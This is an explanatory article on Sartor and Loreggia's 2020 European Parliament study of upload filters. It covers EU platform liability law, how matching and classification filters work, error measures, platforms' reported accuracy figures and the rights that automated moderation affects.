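# Sartor and Loreggia's 2020 European Parliament study on upload filters

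## What is the study, and what was it asked to resolve?

Sartor and Loreggia's *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation* is a 70-page study of how online platforms automatically screen users' posts and how European Union (EU) law should treat that screening. The European Parliament published it on 15 September 2020. Its subtitle, "Upload filters", is the usual name for software that checks a post before it appears on a platform. Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs, which supplies committees with expert advice, commissioned the study at the request of the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). The opinions are the authors' and not necessarily Parliament's.

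Giovanni Sartor is a legal scholar at the European University Institute in Florence. In 2020 he also co-wrote a study for Parliament on what EU data protection law means for artificial intelligence. He later co-edited the Cambridge University Press volume that contains *When the Algorithm Is Not Fully Reliable* (2021), a chapter on people and software working together against hate speech. Andrea Loreggia, a computer scientist who worked on the filtering study under Sartor's supervision, co-wrote a 2019 paper on ethical principles and rights for artificial intelligence.

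Sartor and Loreggia drew on academic literature, EU legislation and judgments, press accounts of filter errors, and the figures that YouTube, Twitter and Facebook publish about their own removals. They ran no experiments or surveys, so the study's factual claims are about as reliable as those sources. The company figures deserve the most caution because each company decides what to count.

The planned Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on the duties of online intermediaries, prompted JURI's study. Intermediaries are the companies that carry, store or organise what other people post. The existing rules, from 2000, protected platforms from having to monitor everything their users did, but newer laws required results that a large platform could hardly deliver without monitoring. The study had to explain what filters can do and suggest what the new law should require, permit or forbid in filtering.

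### The law in 2020

The starting point is the eCommerce Directive of 8 June 2000, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own national law. The eCommerce Directive covers services that transmit data, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it, which means storing information at a user's request. Social networks and video sites have mostly relied on the hosting rule in Article 14.

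Under that rule, a host is not liable for what a user stores as long as it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal. To be protected from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that would make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. Courts and authorities may still order a host to end or prevent an infringement.

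Article 15 forbids member states to impose a general obligation on providers to monitor the information they store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The ban covers only general duties, and the directive's preamble leaves room for monitoring "in a specific case" and for national duties of care to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity. The directive does not define the line between specific and general duties, and much of the later dispute comes from that gap.

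Sartor and Loreggia explain that, under a literal reading of the two articles, states could not require platforms to filter all incoming posts, because that would be a general monitoring duty. Courts then could not hold a platform responsible for failing to filter, so it would bear no responsibility for illegal posts that only automated analysis could have revealed.

The authors find three reasons behind this hands-off approach. Lawmakers wanted to spare a young industry the cost of prevention and lawsuits, they feared that platforms facing liability would delete lawful speech to be safe, and they assumed that nobody could monitor so much material. By 2020 the first and third reasons had weakened considerably, because Google handled more than 90% of web searches in Europe and Facebook more than 80% of social network use, and software could recognise copies of known works fairly reliably.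 The worry about lawful speech remained and had arguably grown, because a wrongful deletion on a dominant platform leaves the speaker with few other places to post.

Platforms that did moderate faced a further difficulty, because the directive's preamble describes the protected activity as technical, automatic and "passive". A company that ranks, recommends and deletes posts does not look passive, and courts in several member states withheld the exemption from such companies. The EU's Court of Justice was less strict, asking whether the platform's role gave it knowledge of, or control over, the particular items. A platform could still reasonably fear that it would lose its protection by screening carefully. In 2017 the European Commission said that proactive measures do not in themselves forfeit the exemption, but this was in a policy communication, which does not bind courts.

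Legislators meanwhile began to ask more of platforms. A German law of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours from notification to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days to remove less obvious ones, with fines of up to €50 million for repeated failure. Deadlines like these encourage platforms to use filters, even though they don't mention them. *The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) cites another scholar's description of upload filters as "a de facto must" for platforms that want to avoid liability, especially where removal times are short.

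At EU level the study singles out two directives. The first is the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, formally *Directive 2010/13/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), to which a 2018 amendment added Article 28b. Member states must ensure that video-sharing platforms take "appropriate measures" to protect minors from harmful videos, and the general public from incitement to hatred or violence and from certain criminal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Sartor and Loreggia rightly present this as a duty to moderate actively, but it puts less pressure on platforms to use upload filters than their account suggests. The measures listed in Article 28b include flagging tools, age verification, parental controls and complaint procedures, and a sentence in its third paragraph, which the study does not discuss, rules out any "upload-filtering" that would breach the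 ban on general monitoring.

The 2019 Copyright Directive goes much further. Its Article 17, *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, treats a service such as YouTube as itself communicating a work to the public when a user uploads it. The service therefore needs the copyright holder's permission, and for these cases it loses the hosting exemption. Without permission it is liable unless it can show three things:

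- it made best efforts to get permission;
- it made best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep unavailable the specific works about which rightholders had given it the necessary information;
- it acted quickly on sufficiently substantiated notices, and made best efforts to stop the same works from coming back.

The article does not use the word "filter", but its requirements lead to filters. If a film studio sends a video platform the data needed to recognise a film and asks it to keep the film off the site, the platform has to compare every upload with that data. It has to do so before publication, because a film that anyone could watch for an afternoon has not been kept unavailable. An employee could check forty uploads a day, but a site with hundreds of thousands needs software, which is called an upload filter. The duty to stop a removed film from being uploaded again also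 leads to filters.

Sartor and Loreggia write cautiously that compliance "may require" automated tools. The German government had been more direct after the directive's adoption in April 2019, saying that upload filters were likely and that states could avoid them only "as far as possible", according to WIPR's *Upload filters are 'likely' under Copyright Directive* (2019). In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice confirmed that platforms must in effect review uploads in advance and, depending on the number of files and the type of work, must use automatic tools to do it. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the intervening parties could name an alternative, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17 survives but freedom of expression safeguards are key* (2022).

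Article 17 also contains limits. What counts as best efforts depends on the size and audience of the service, the type of works, and the cost and availability of suitable tools. A service less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million need only seek permission and respond to notices, though once it passes 5 million monthly visitors it must also try to keep removed works from returning. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and users may rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Users must have a way to complain, and a person must review decisions to remove or block. The article also "shall not lead to any general monitoring obligation", yet a platform may have to check every upload against a list to comply with it.

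None of this was settled when the study came out, and Sartor and Loreggia were advising on a new law before the previous one had taken effect. On 24 May 2019, Poland had asked the Court to annul the central parts of Article 17, according to the Court's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), and the case was still pending. The European Commission (2021) issued its guidance on the article only on 4 June 2021, three days before the deadline for national laws. Most member states had still not acted by then, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 guidance* (2021).

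### Moderation, filtering and three layers of rules

The study uses "moderation" to mean the whole governance of an online community: who may join, whom moderators expel, what happens to the content, and how members learn the community's norms. Public argument about upload filters tends to treat moderation as deletion. Besides deleting a post, moderators can edit it, add a comment or a warning, move it up or down in a ranking, or combine contributions from many users, as Wikipedia's editors do.

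Sartor and Loreggia argue that online communities need moderation because good contributions do not reliably drive out bad ones. Spam buries useful posts, and harassment drives people away. Much of the damage comes from legal material. Rudeness that falls short of defamation can ruin a discussion forum, and a lawful nude photograph may be inappropriate in a group for schoolchildren. They therefore defend a platform's freedom, within limits, to apply stricter standards than the law does.

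Filtering is the part of moderation that classifies users' content to decide whether, to whom and how prominently a platform shows it. Examples include hiding a video from minors and ranking a post lower in search results. Sartor and Loreggia sort filters by five questions.

| Question | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | Centralised, with uniform rules; decentralised, with many moderators and differing rules | YouTube; Reddit |
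| When? | Ex ante, before publication; ex post, after it | A blogger who reads comments before posting them; removal of a video already online |
| On whose initiative? | Reactive, after a complaint; proactive, through the platform's own search | A user's flag; automatic copyright matching |
| How openly? | Secret or transparent; if transparent, open to challenge or not | Silent removal; a notice with a right of appeal |
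| By whom? | People, software or both | A blogger; copyright matching; hate speech detection on large platforms |

An upload filter is automated and screens posts before publication. It is also proactive, because users can't complain about a post they haven't seen. Upload filters can still differ in other ways, such as whether users learn why a post was blocked, whether they can appeal, and whether a person reviews doubtful cases. Most of the study's later proposals concern these choices. The grid also helps in reading the study's evidence, a good part of which concerns software that finds posts already online. Those results don't necessarily apply to screening before publication.

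The study distinguishes three layers of legal regulation. Primary regulation addresses speakers directly, through rules on defamation, hate speech or copyright. It remains necessary, but online communities are huge, many users are hard to trace, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. Secondary regulation, an idea the authors take from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, works through intermediaries. The law obliges platforms to take certain precautions, help with law enforcement, or pay for harm their users cause, which gives them a reason to steer what users do. Platforms may then protect themselves by deleting lawful posts too, an effect known as collateral censorship. Tertiary regulation, which the authors add for the EU, binds the regulators. Article 15 of the eCommerce Directive is an example, since it limits what member states may demand of platforms. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive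 combines secondary and tertiary regulation, because it leads to duties for platforms and also limits how far states may take those duties.

### One post through the system

Large platforms rarely leave filtering entirely to software. The study describes a hybrid model. For example, if a user quotes a racist insult to condemn it, the filter examines the text and can reach one of three results.

If the filter classifies the post as clearly harmless, the post goes online, where other users may still flag it. If the filter classifies it as clearly harmful, perhaps because it detects the insult but not the condemnation, the system removes the post without human review. If the classification is uncertain, a human moderator decides whether to publish or block the post. A user whose post the filter removed can complain, which also sends the case to a moderator. If the moderator sees that the user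 quoted the insult to condemn it and restores the post, the platform can add this decision to the filter's training examples so that the next version handles similar posts better.

Sartor and Loreggia say little about two features of the design that matter a great deal in practice. The first is where the platform draws the lines between clear and uncertain cases. A wide uncertain band means more human judgment, delay and expense, while a narrow one leaves nearly everything to the software. The second is the dependence on complaints. When the filter is confident but wrong, moderators see the mistake only if someone objects, so if most users don't, the filter gets few chances to learn from such errors.

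Sartor and Loreggia argue that regulation of filtering should both prevent or limit the harm from unlawful and inappropriate content and preserve, or even facilitate, beneficial speech and civil exchange. They acknowledge that these aims often conflict, because stricter screening usually catches more innocent posts too. For the same reason, they judge a filter as part of a system that also includes moderators, their guidelines and workloads, the users who flag and appeal, and the remedies open to them. When harmful material gets through or a good post disappears, the platform as a whole has failed, though sometimes nobody is to blame, since careful people with the best available tools will still make mistakes. The approach seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on the remedies, and an appeal that succeeds after a week does little for someone who was posting about a demonstration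 that same afternoon.

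## How do upload filters work, and how often are they wrong?

The more often a filter is wrong, the more a platform has to correct on appeal. The error rate depends largely on the filter's task. Some filters check whether an upload copies something already on a list. Others have to classify posts that nobody has assessed before, which is much harder. Sartor and Loreggia describe the techniques for both.

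### Recognising a known item

The simplest technique compares metadata, the descriptive information that comes with a file, such as a song's title, performer and length. The platform searches uploads for metadata that match a protected work and blocks or flags the files it finds. The search fails if a file has no metadata, and gives wrong results if the metadata are incorrect or two different songs share a title.

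Hashing turns the contents of a file into a short code, which the platform compares with the codes of unwanted files. A match means that the two files are identical. But any change to a file produces a different code, so a film saved in another format no longer matches, even if viewers would notice no difference.

Fingerprinting avoids this problem by storing characteristic features of a work, such as the frequencies in a recording or the brightness levels and moving objects in a video. It can recognise a work whose colour, size or format has changed, as long as those features remain, but it is more complex and expensive than hashing. YouTube's Content ID uses fingerprinting to compare uploads with files supplied by copyright holders, who decide whether to block a matching video, earn money from it or only track it. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child sexual abuse, also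 counts as fingerprinting because it tolerates small alterations, although Sartor and Loreggia describe it as a hash tool.

Matching can still go wrong. In 2018 Content ID produced five copyright claims against a musician's ten-hour video of white noise, because other people had published white noise as a sleep aid. In the first half of 2021 YouTube videos received more than 729 million copyright claims, 99% of them from Content ID, and about 2.2 million, or less than 1%, failed after uploaders disputed them, as Sato (2021) reported for The Verge. But uploaders won 60% of their disputes, which implies that they disputed only about one claim in 200, and nobody checked the undisputed claims in the same way.

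Even a correct match shows only that a video contains part of a film, not whether the uploader is reviewing, parodying or simply copying the film. Sartor and Loreggia write that it is usually clear whether an item infringes copyright. This is true of a complete film but much less so of a thirty-second clip.

### Judging a new item

A blacklist is a list of unwanted words or passages that the filter looks for in each text. This method is inexpensive and works well enough for swearwords in a game's chat room. But it also flags texts that quote an insult to condemn it, and it misses hatred expressed in polite language.

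Filters can use natural language processing to analyse the meaning of a text. Traditionally, the software splits the text into words, labels each one as a noun, verb and so on, and works out the structure of the sentences. It then identifies names, the topic, and whether the writer's attitude is positive or negative. By 2020 machine learning had largely replaced hand-written rules. Engineers supply a training set of posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, and the system adjusts itself until its labels resemble theirs. Some successful systems used very crude representations of text, such as a "bag of words", which records which words occur but not their order, so "Ann insulted Bob" and "Bob insulted Ann" are represented identically.

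Image classifiers also learn from labelled examples, usually with neural networks, layers of simple calculating units whose connections change during training. They can detect nudity in a photograph that isn't on any list, but they may not distinguish a person from a work of art. Sartor and Loreggia mention the removal of pictures of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid and of the Neptune statue in Bologna. Memes are even harder to classify, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together, and the joke often depends on a cultural reference. For speech, the software transcribes the audio and then filters the text, so mistakes in the transcript affect the filtering.

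Facebook's Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, one of the more advanced systems in the study, analyses a post's images, text and comments together. Facebook removed about 4.4 million items of drug-sale content in the third quarter of 2019 and said it had detected 97.6% of them proactively. That percentage is the share of removals that began with Facebook's own search. It doesn't measure accuracy, because it could be just as high if many of the removals were wrong.

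All of these techniques are open to evasion, since people can alter what they post until a filter no longer recognises it.

### Measuring the errors

A filter can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error. A true positive (TP) is a harmful post that the filter blocks, and a true negative (TN) is an acceptable post that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is an acceptable post that it blocks, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful post that it lets through. Sartor and Loreggia list four measures based on the number of posts in each category.

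| Measure | What it gives | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of harmful posts that the filter blocks | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable posts that it lets through | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Precision | Share of blocked posts that really are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts that it classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) |

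These definitions, from section 3.5.1 of the study, are correct, but section 2.4.6 swaps the labels and calls wrongly blocked lawful posts false negatives. Anyone quoting that passage should reverse them. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains one of these measures, has a similar error in its worked example, where "incorrectly" should be "correctly".

How often a filter appears to be wrong depends on the measure used, as an invented example shows. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% blocks 9,000 harmful posts and misses 1,000. It also blocks 1% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, which is 9,900. More than half of the posts it blocks are therefore acceptable, although its accuracy is 98.9%. The table compares this filter with a stricter one and with one that blocks nothing.

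| | Blocks nothing | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts blocked | 0 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmful posts missed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Acceptable posts blocked | 0 | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| Precision | Not defined | About 48% | About 24% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% | 97.0% |

The useless filter has the highest accuracy. The stricter filter catches 500 more harmful posts than the middle one, but it also blocks 19,800 more acceptable posts, or about 40 for each extra harmful post it catches.

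Sartor and Loreggia equate this conflict between the two kinds of error with a trade-off between recall and precision. The two aren't quite equivalent, because precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If only 0.1% of the posts in the example were harmful, the middle filter's precision would fall to about 8%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Meta moved towards fewer false positives in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States and little change in the amount of violating content for most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the reduction, and that spam removals had dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter.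 Social Media Today remarked of later Meta figures that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. The reported reduction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's filters improved.

### What YouTube's figures show

The study's data on removals and appeals come closest to a measured error rate. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 5,711,586 videos after automatic flagging and 399,422 after human flagging. It received 165,941 appeals, about 2.7% of the removals, and 41,059 of those appeals (almost 25%) succeeded.

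The number of removals includes both correct decisions and mistakes, so it doesn't show how many videos were wrongly removed. It can rise because people upload more harmful videos, detection improves, or the platform tolerates more false positives. In the following quarter, YouTube relied more on filters because the pandemic kept most of its reviewers out of the office, and it removed over 11.4 million videos, according to The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter*.

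Appeals are not a much better guide to the error rate. The 41,059 successful appeals equal 0.7% of removals, but this would be the error rate only if every user whose video was wrongly removed had appealed and YouTube had decided every appeal correctly. Applying the 25% success rate to all removals would give about 1.5 million mistakes, but that assumes users who appeal are typical, and those with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Both calculations also leave out harmful videos that the filter missed. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, users have 30 days to appeal, so some of the quarter's appeals concern removals from the quarter before.

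Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, found the 22% success rate for appeals in an earlier set of figures reassuring. Koval said that a very high rate would suggest many wrong removals, while a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes. By that reasoning, almost any middling rate would look healthy, so the 22% figure should be read with caution. The same applies to more recent European Commission data, which show that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally since the DSA began to apply.

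### Context and the problem of the right answer

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the murders from a helmet camera. Neither software nor human moderators kept the video off YouTube, Facebook and other platforms. Yet YouTube had removed thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria, some of which could have been evidence in war crimes trials. Sartor and Loreggia compare these cases because the footage looked very similar but its purpose was entirely different.

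Fingerprinting could catch copies of the Christchurch video only after someone had identified the original, and it would then also match a news report that included a clip. A classifier strict enough to catch the original livestream would probably have deleted much of the Syrian footage too.

People may also disagree about what the right decision is. Engineers test a system against answers they treat as correct, which they call the "ground truth". In moderation, these answers are human judgments about laws, guidelines and social norms, and there is no independent way to check them. The same kind of judgment both trains a filter and tests it. If the people who label the posts tend to find a dialect rude, the filter will learn to block it, and a test based on their labels will count those blocks as correct.

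A change in how reviewers label samples can look like a change in what users post. Instagram's rate of adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new training and procedures for the reviewers.

Sartor and Loreggia's evidence of bias comes mostly from press reports, such as those about the removal of sex workers' pages and of material about LGBTQ+ books. Research supports the general concern that filters are biased. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, review studies in which classifiers reacted to words that merely name a group, had difficulty with posts opposing hatred, and gave disproportionate scores to dialect. Newer models also have this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models on tweets containing slurs that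 the targeted groups sometimes use positively among themselves. The models' agreement with human annotators was low for some slurs, and general-purpose models did not consistently do better or worse than models built for moderation.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some of the limits that Sartor and Loreggia described have eased since 2020. The classifiers they described learned a fixed standard, so a platform that changed its rules might need new labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, can take the rules and earlier decisions in its instructions. Some LLMs can also interpret pictures and text together, which helps with memes. The trade-off between the two kinds of error and the dependence on human judgments remain.

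Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several foundation models on posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe under Bluesky's rules. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of these, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Bluesky's own system flagged only unsafe posts but caught just 12% of them.

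Gemini is clearly the better detector, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were acceptable. The reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 15 of the 973 acceptable posts, but, as in the invented example, unsafe posts were so rare that these mistakes made up a large share of its flags. The percentages are rough because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, and newer models may do better. None of the models flagged any of a further 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, so the mistakes may mainly affect ordinary users.

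Two other tests give very different impressions of how well LLMs match human judgment. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used comments on news articles, 7.5% of which people had labelled toxic. When researchers set the models to flag the same share, Anthropic's Sonnet caught 38% of the toxic comments and a Qwen model caught 28%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an LLM whose accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' when policy specialists supplied the reference labels. Part of the difference may be that this LLM worked from a written policy, while "toxic" is more open to interpretation. The human labels also depended on the number of reviewers, since the majority view of three differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

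The largest platforms now publish precision and recall under the DSA. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight of them gave for the second half of 2025, including these five:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
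| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube probably counted something in an unusual way. Taken literally, its figures mean that its systems missed nearly everything they should have caught and were still 98.9% accurate, as a filter that blocks nothing can be, yet YouTube also reports millions of removals. TikTok's figures raise similar doubts. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its report for the next half, on the Commission's common template, gave 91.8%. A change of method seems a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in accuracy.

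TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Even if the precision of 97.6% still held, more than 2 million of those automated removals would have been mistakes.

Meta's separate worldwide estimates are more informative, because the company explains how it makes them. Reviewers recheck samples of removed posts to decide whether each broke the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision, the share of removals that were correct, of above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reports that wrongly removed posts were less than 0.1% of everything users produced, but users produce hundreds of billions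 of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. These estimates cover decisions by people as well as software, and they don't count harmful posts that stayed up.

Sartor and Loreggia called neural networks opaque because nobody can extract a meaningful reason from their calculations. An LLM can write out a reason and cite a rule, which at least gives the user something to contest, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models for reasons, each left about half of Bluesky's 177 policy rules uncited, and the models tended to cite different rules when they disagreed about a post.

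Cost was a further obstacle in 2020. Google had invested about $100 million in Content ID by 2018. Smaller platforms could rent matching software from Audible Magic, but prices ran from $1,000 a month for up to 1,000 videos to $28,000 for up to 10 million, so small customers paid far more per video. Platforms no longer need to train their own model to judge new posts. Running Gemini on the 4,000 Bluesky posts in the full test cost $26 to $49, or roughly one cent a post. Speed is still a problem for screening before publication. Gemma 4, which platforms can run themselves, handled about 49 posts with text and images a minute under the full policy. At that rate a million posts would take two weeks, so a large platform would have to run many copies at once or use a faster filter to choose which posts to send to the model.

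## Which rights do filters put at risk, and when may the law require them?

As filters become cheaper and more accurate, platforms find it harder to argue that they can't screen everything. Whether the law may require them to then depends mainly on how screening affects people's rights.

### Rights on both sides

The study gives most attention to freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect both speaking and receiving information, so a filter that wrongly blocks a video affects its would-be viewers as well as the uploader. The Convention allows a state to restrict this freedom only when the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society".

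Filters also affect privacy and data protection. They have to scan everyone's posts to find the few that match, and a match can reveal who posted the material. Sartor and Loreggia ask how far preventing abuse justifies this surveillance, and they name China and Egypt as countries where filtering has helped to identify political opponents. A filter can also discriminate by blocking posts by or about one group more often than others, which makes that group less visible even when the overall error rate is low. An expensive filtering duty restricts a right of the platforms themselves, the freedom to conduct a business.

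People harmed by posts have rights too. A false accusation damages someone's reputation, an intimate picture violates their privacy, and a pirated film infringes the copyright holder's property rights. Sartor and Loreggia want both the author of a post and the person it harms to be able to challenge an automated decision. Existing procedures sometimes involve only one of them. For example, since the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, but the publishers of the linked pages have no say in that procedure.

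### What liability makes platforms do

Sartor and Loreggia argue that if a platform were liable for every unlawful post, however careful it had been, it would remove a great deal of lawful speech. Suppose, for example, that each post earns the platform one cent in advertising and each unlawful post costs it €1,000 in damages. The platform then does better by deleting any post with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unlawful. It ignores the speaker's loss because it doesn't bear that loss. Examining a post properly would cost more than the cent it earns, so the platform uses strict and rigid criteria, and may ban useful contributors as well.

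The opposite mistake is to hold platforms liable only if they moderate. American courts came close to this in the 1990s, when some treated moderation as editorial control and held companies that moderated responsible for their users' posts. A company could avoid that risk by not moderating. Congress responded with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. (The study dates the act to 1999, but Congress passed it in 1996.) Sartor and Loreggia expect European platforms to have the same incentive not to moderate if doing so risks their hosting exemption, and they predict more unlawful and abusive content as a result.

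Both predictions are plausible, but Sartor and Loreggia support them with reasoning rather than measurements. Platforms also have commercial motives that counter these effects. Users may leave a site that deletes too much, and a site full of abuse repels users and advertisers even where the law demands nothing. The argument therefore shows which way liability pushes a platform, but not how far.

### Weighing lawful against unlawful speech

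Sartor and Loreggia propose that liability rules should maximize the importance of the unlawful speech they stop minus the importance of the lawful speech they stop along with it. By this test, legislators should extend liability only while the benefit of stopping more unlawful speech exceeds the loss of more lawful speech.

In the invented example of a million posts, the stricter filter blocked about 40 more acceptable posts for each extra harmful one it caught. By this test, using the stricter filter is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful post matters about 40 times as much as keeping one acceptable post online. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for images of child abuse, but few would for mild insults. This is a reason to set different duties for different kinds of unlawful content.

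People can estimate the number of posts on each side by checking random samples, including posts that the filter let through. It is much harder to count the posts that users never write because they expect a filter to block them. There is also no unit for a post's importance, so a deleted holiday clip and a deleted recording of a war crime each count as one false positive. The total doesn't show who bears the loss either, since it would be the same if all the wrongly blocked posts came from one minority.

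Even when the total gains outweigh the losses, Article 52(1) of the EU Charter requires any restriction of a right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The study's test is most useful as a way to make legislators state what lawful speech they expect to lose and why the gain is worth it, but they can't use it to calculate the right level of liability.

### Lawful posts that a platform doesn't want

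Much of what platforms remove is legal. Sartor and Loreggia defend a platform's freedom to remove it, because freedom of expression doesn't oblige private organisations to distribute everything the law permits. Without standards stricter than the law, shy people or those in a weak social position would be the first to leave. The authors also value differences between communities' standards, since people can then choose a community that suits them. Platforms can also let users hide unwanted posts for themselves instead of removing them for everyone.

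Sartor and Loreggia do not think platforms should be free to remove lawful posts arbitrarily. In their view, whether a platform may exclude a lawful post depends on how much the post matters to the speaker or to society, whether the platform has a sound and proportionate reason, and whether the speaker has an equivalent way to reach people. Their clearest example of speech that should not be excluded is peaceful, non-abusive political speech on Facebook or in Google's search results. A small gardening forum can exclude political posts without much harm, because the speakers can easily post elsewhere.

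The Convention binds states, so the legal question is whether a state must step in when a private company silences someone. Sartor and Loreggia find that the European Court of Human Rights has given contrasting answers. In *Verein gegen Tierfabriken v Switzerland* (2001), it found a violation after a private broadcaster refused an animal rights commercial. In *Appleby*, it held that activists had no right to protest in a privately owned shopping centre. The rulings may be easier to reconcile than Sartor and Loreggia suggest, because the broadcaster dominated its market. That would fit their emphasis on whether the speaker has another place to speak.

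Twitter's terms of service then allowed it to remove any content at any time. Sartor and Loreggia suggest that such a clause may be unfair under EU consumer law, since users rarely read the terms and have few alternatives to the leading services.

Sartor and Loreggia also argue that a platform acts as an editor, and should be responsible for everything it publishes, if it selects posts on policy grounds rather than to remove objectionable or worthless material. This would be difficult to enforce, because a platform that dislikes a political party can call the party's posts objectionable, and a court would have to establish the real motive.

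### Are upload filters a form of censorship?

Critics object that an upload filter is a prior restraint, a restriction that takes effect before publication. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, recalls that in 1971 three judges of the US Supreme Court complained about having less than a week to decide whether the government could stop newspapers from publishing a report on the Vietnam War. Upload filters make millions of such decisions. Blocking a post before publication also removes a safeguard, because readers can't object to the loss of something they never saw. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints but subjects them to "the most careful scrutiny" and examines the procedures that protect against arbitrary decisions.

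Sartor and Loreggia answer the charge of censorship by arguing that private communities need moderation and have no general duty to carry lawful speech. They add that users should be able to contest a filter's decisions before a person. This is a reasonable defence of a filter that a platform chooses for itself, but a much weaker one when the law leaves the platform no real choice. They partly concede this when they warn of collateral censorship.

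The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) confirmed the difference in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the challenge to Article 17 of the Copyright Directive. Parliament and the Council denied that the article restricted users' expression and argued that the legislature was not responsible for any restriction. The CJEU rejected both claims, holding that filtering before publication limits freedom of expression and that this limit was "the direct consequence" of the liability the legislature had created. A legislature therefore can't avoid responsibility for a filter by having a private company install it.

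The European Court of Human Rights has shown some openness to filters. In *Delfi* (2015), it upheld an Estonian decision against a news site that had failed to remove hateful readers' comments, although nobody had complained about them individually. Vargas Penagos also cites *Sanchez v France* (2023), in which the court called some later moderation or automatic filtering "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments, even without a complaint. The court's aim in that passage was to find and delete comments quickly, which supports searching published posts at least as much as blocking posts before publication.

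### From one file to a whole category

Article 15 of the eCommerce Directive bans general monitoring duties but allows specific ones. Sartor and Loreggia set out six duties of increasing breadth to show how difficult it is to separate the two kinds. The right-hand column adds what a platform would need to comply.

| What the platform must remove or block | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One copy of an identified file | A video at a given web address | The address |
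| 2. All copies now on the platform | Every copy of that video | Hashing or fingerprinting |
| 3. Future copies as well | The same video, uploaded next month | The same check on every new upload |
| 4. Altered versions with the same unlawful meaning | A shortened copy | Fingerprinting that tolerates the changes |
| 5. Other content that is similar and equally unlawful | A new post that repeats a defamatory claim | Software that interprets meaning |
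| 6. Everything in an unlawful category | Terrorist propaganda; unauthorised copies of any work in a database | A classifier; fingerprinting for the database |

To block future copies, a platform must check every upload. If "general" meant examining everyone's posts, the ban on general monitoring would apply to this duty and all the later ones. The later duties widen what the platform looks for, but it examines the same number of posts. A legally broader duty can also be technically easier to meet. Matching uploads against a database of songs, for example, falls into the broadest category but is one of the easier tasks for software.

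Sartor and Loreggia conclude that the CJEU has no precise criterion for deciding whether a duty is "general". In their view, the court weighs a duty's benefits against its harm to rights and social values, then calls the duty specific if the benefits are greater and general if they are not. Their main examples are two judgments with opposite results.

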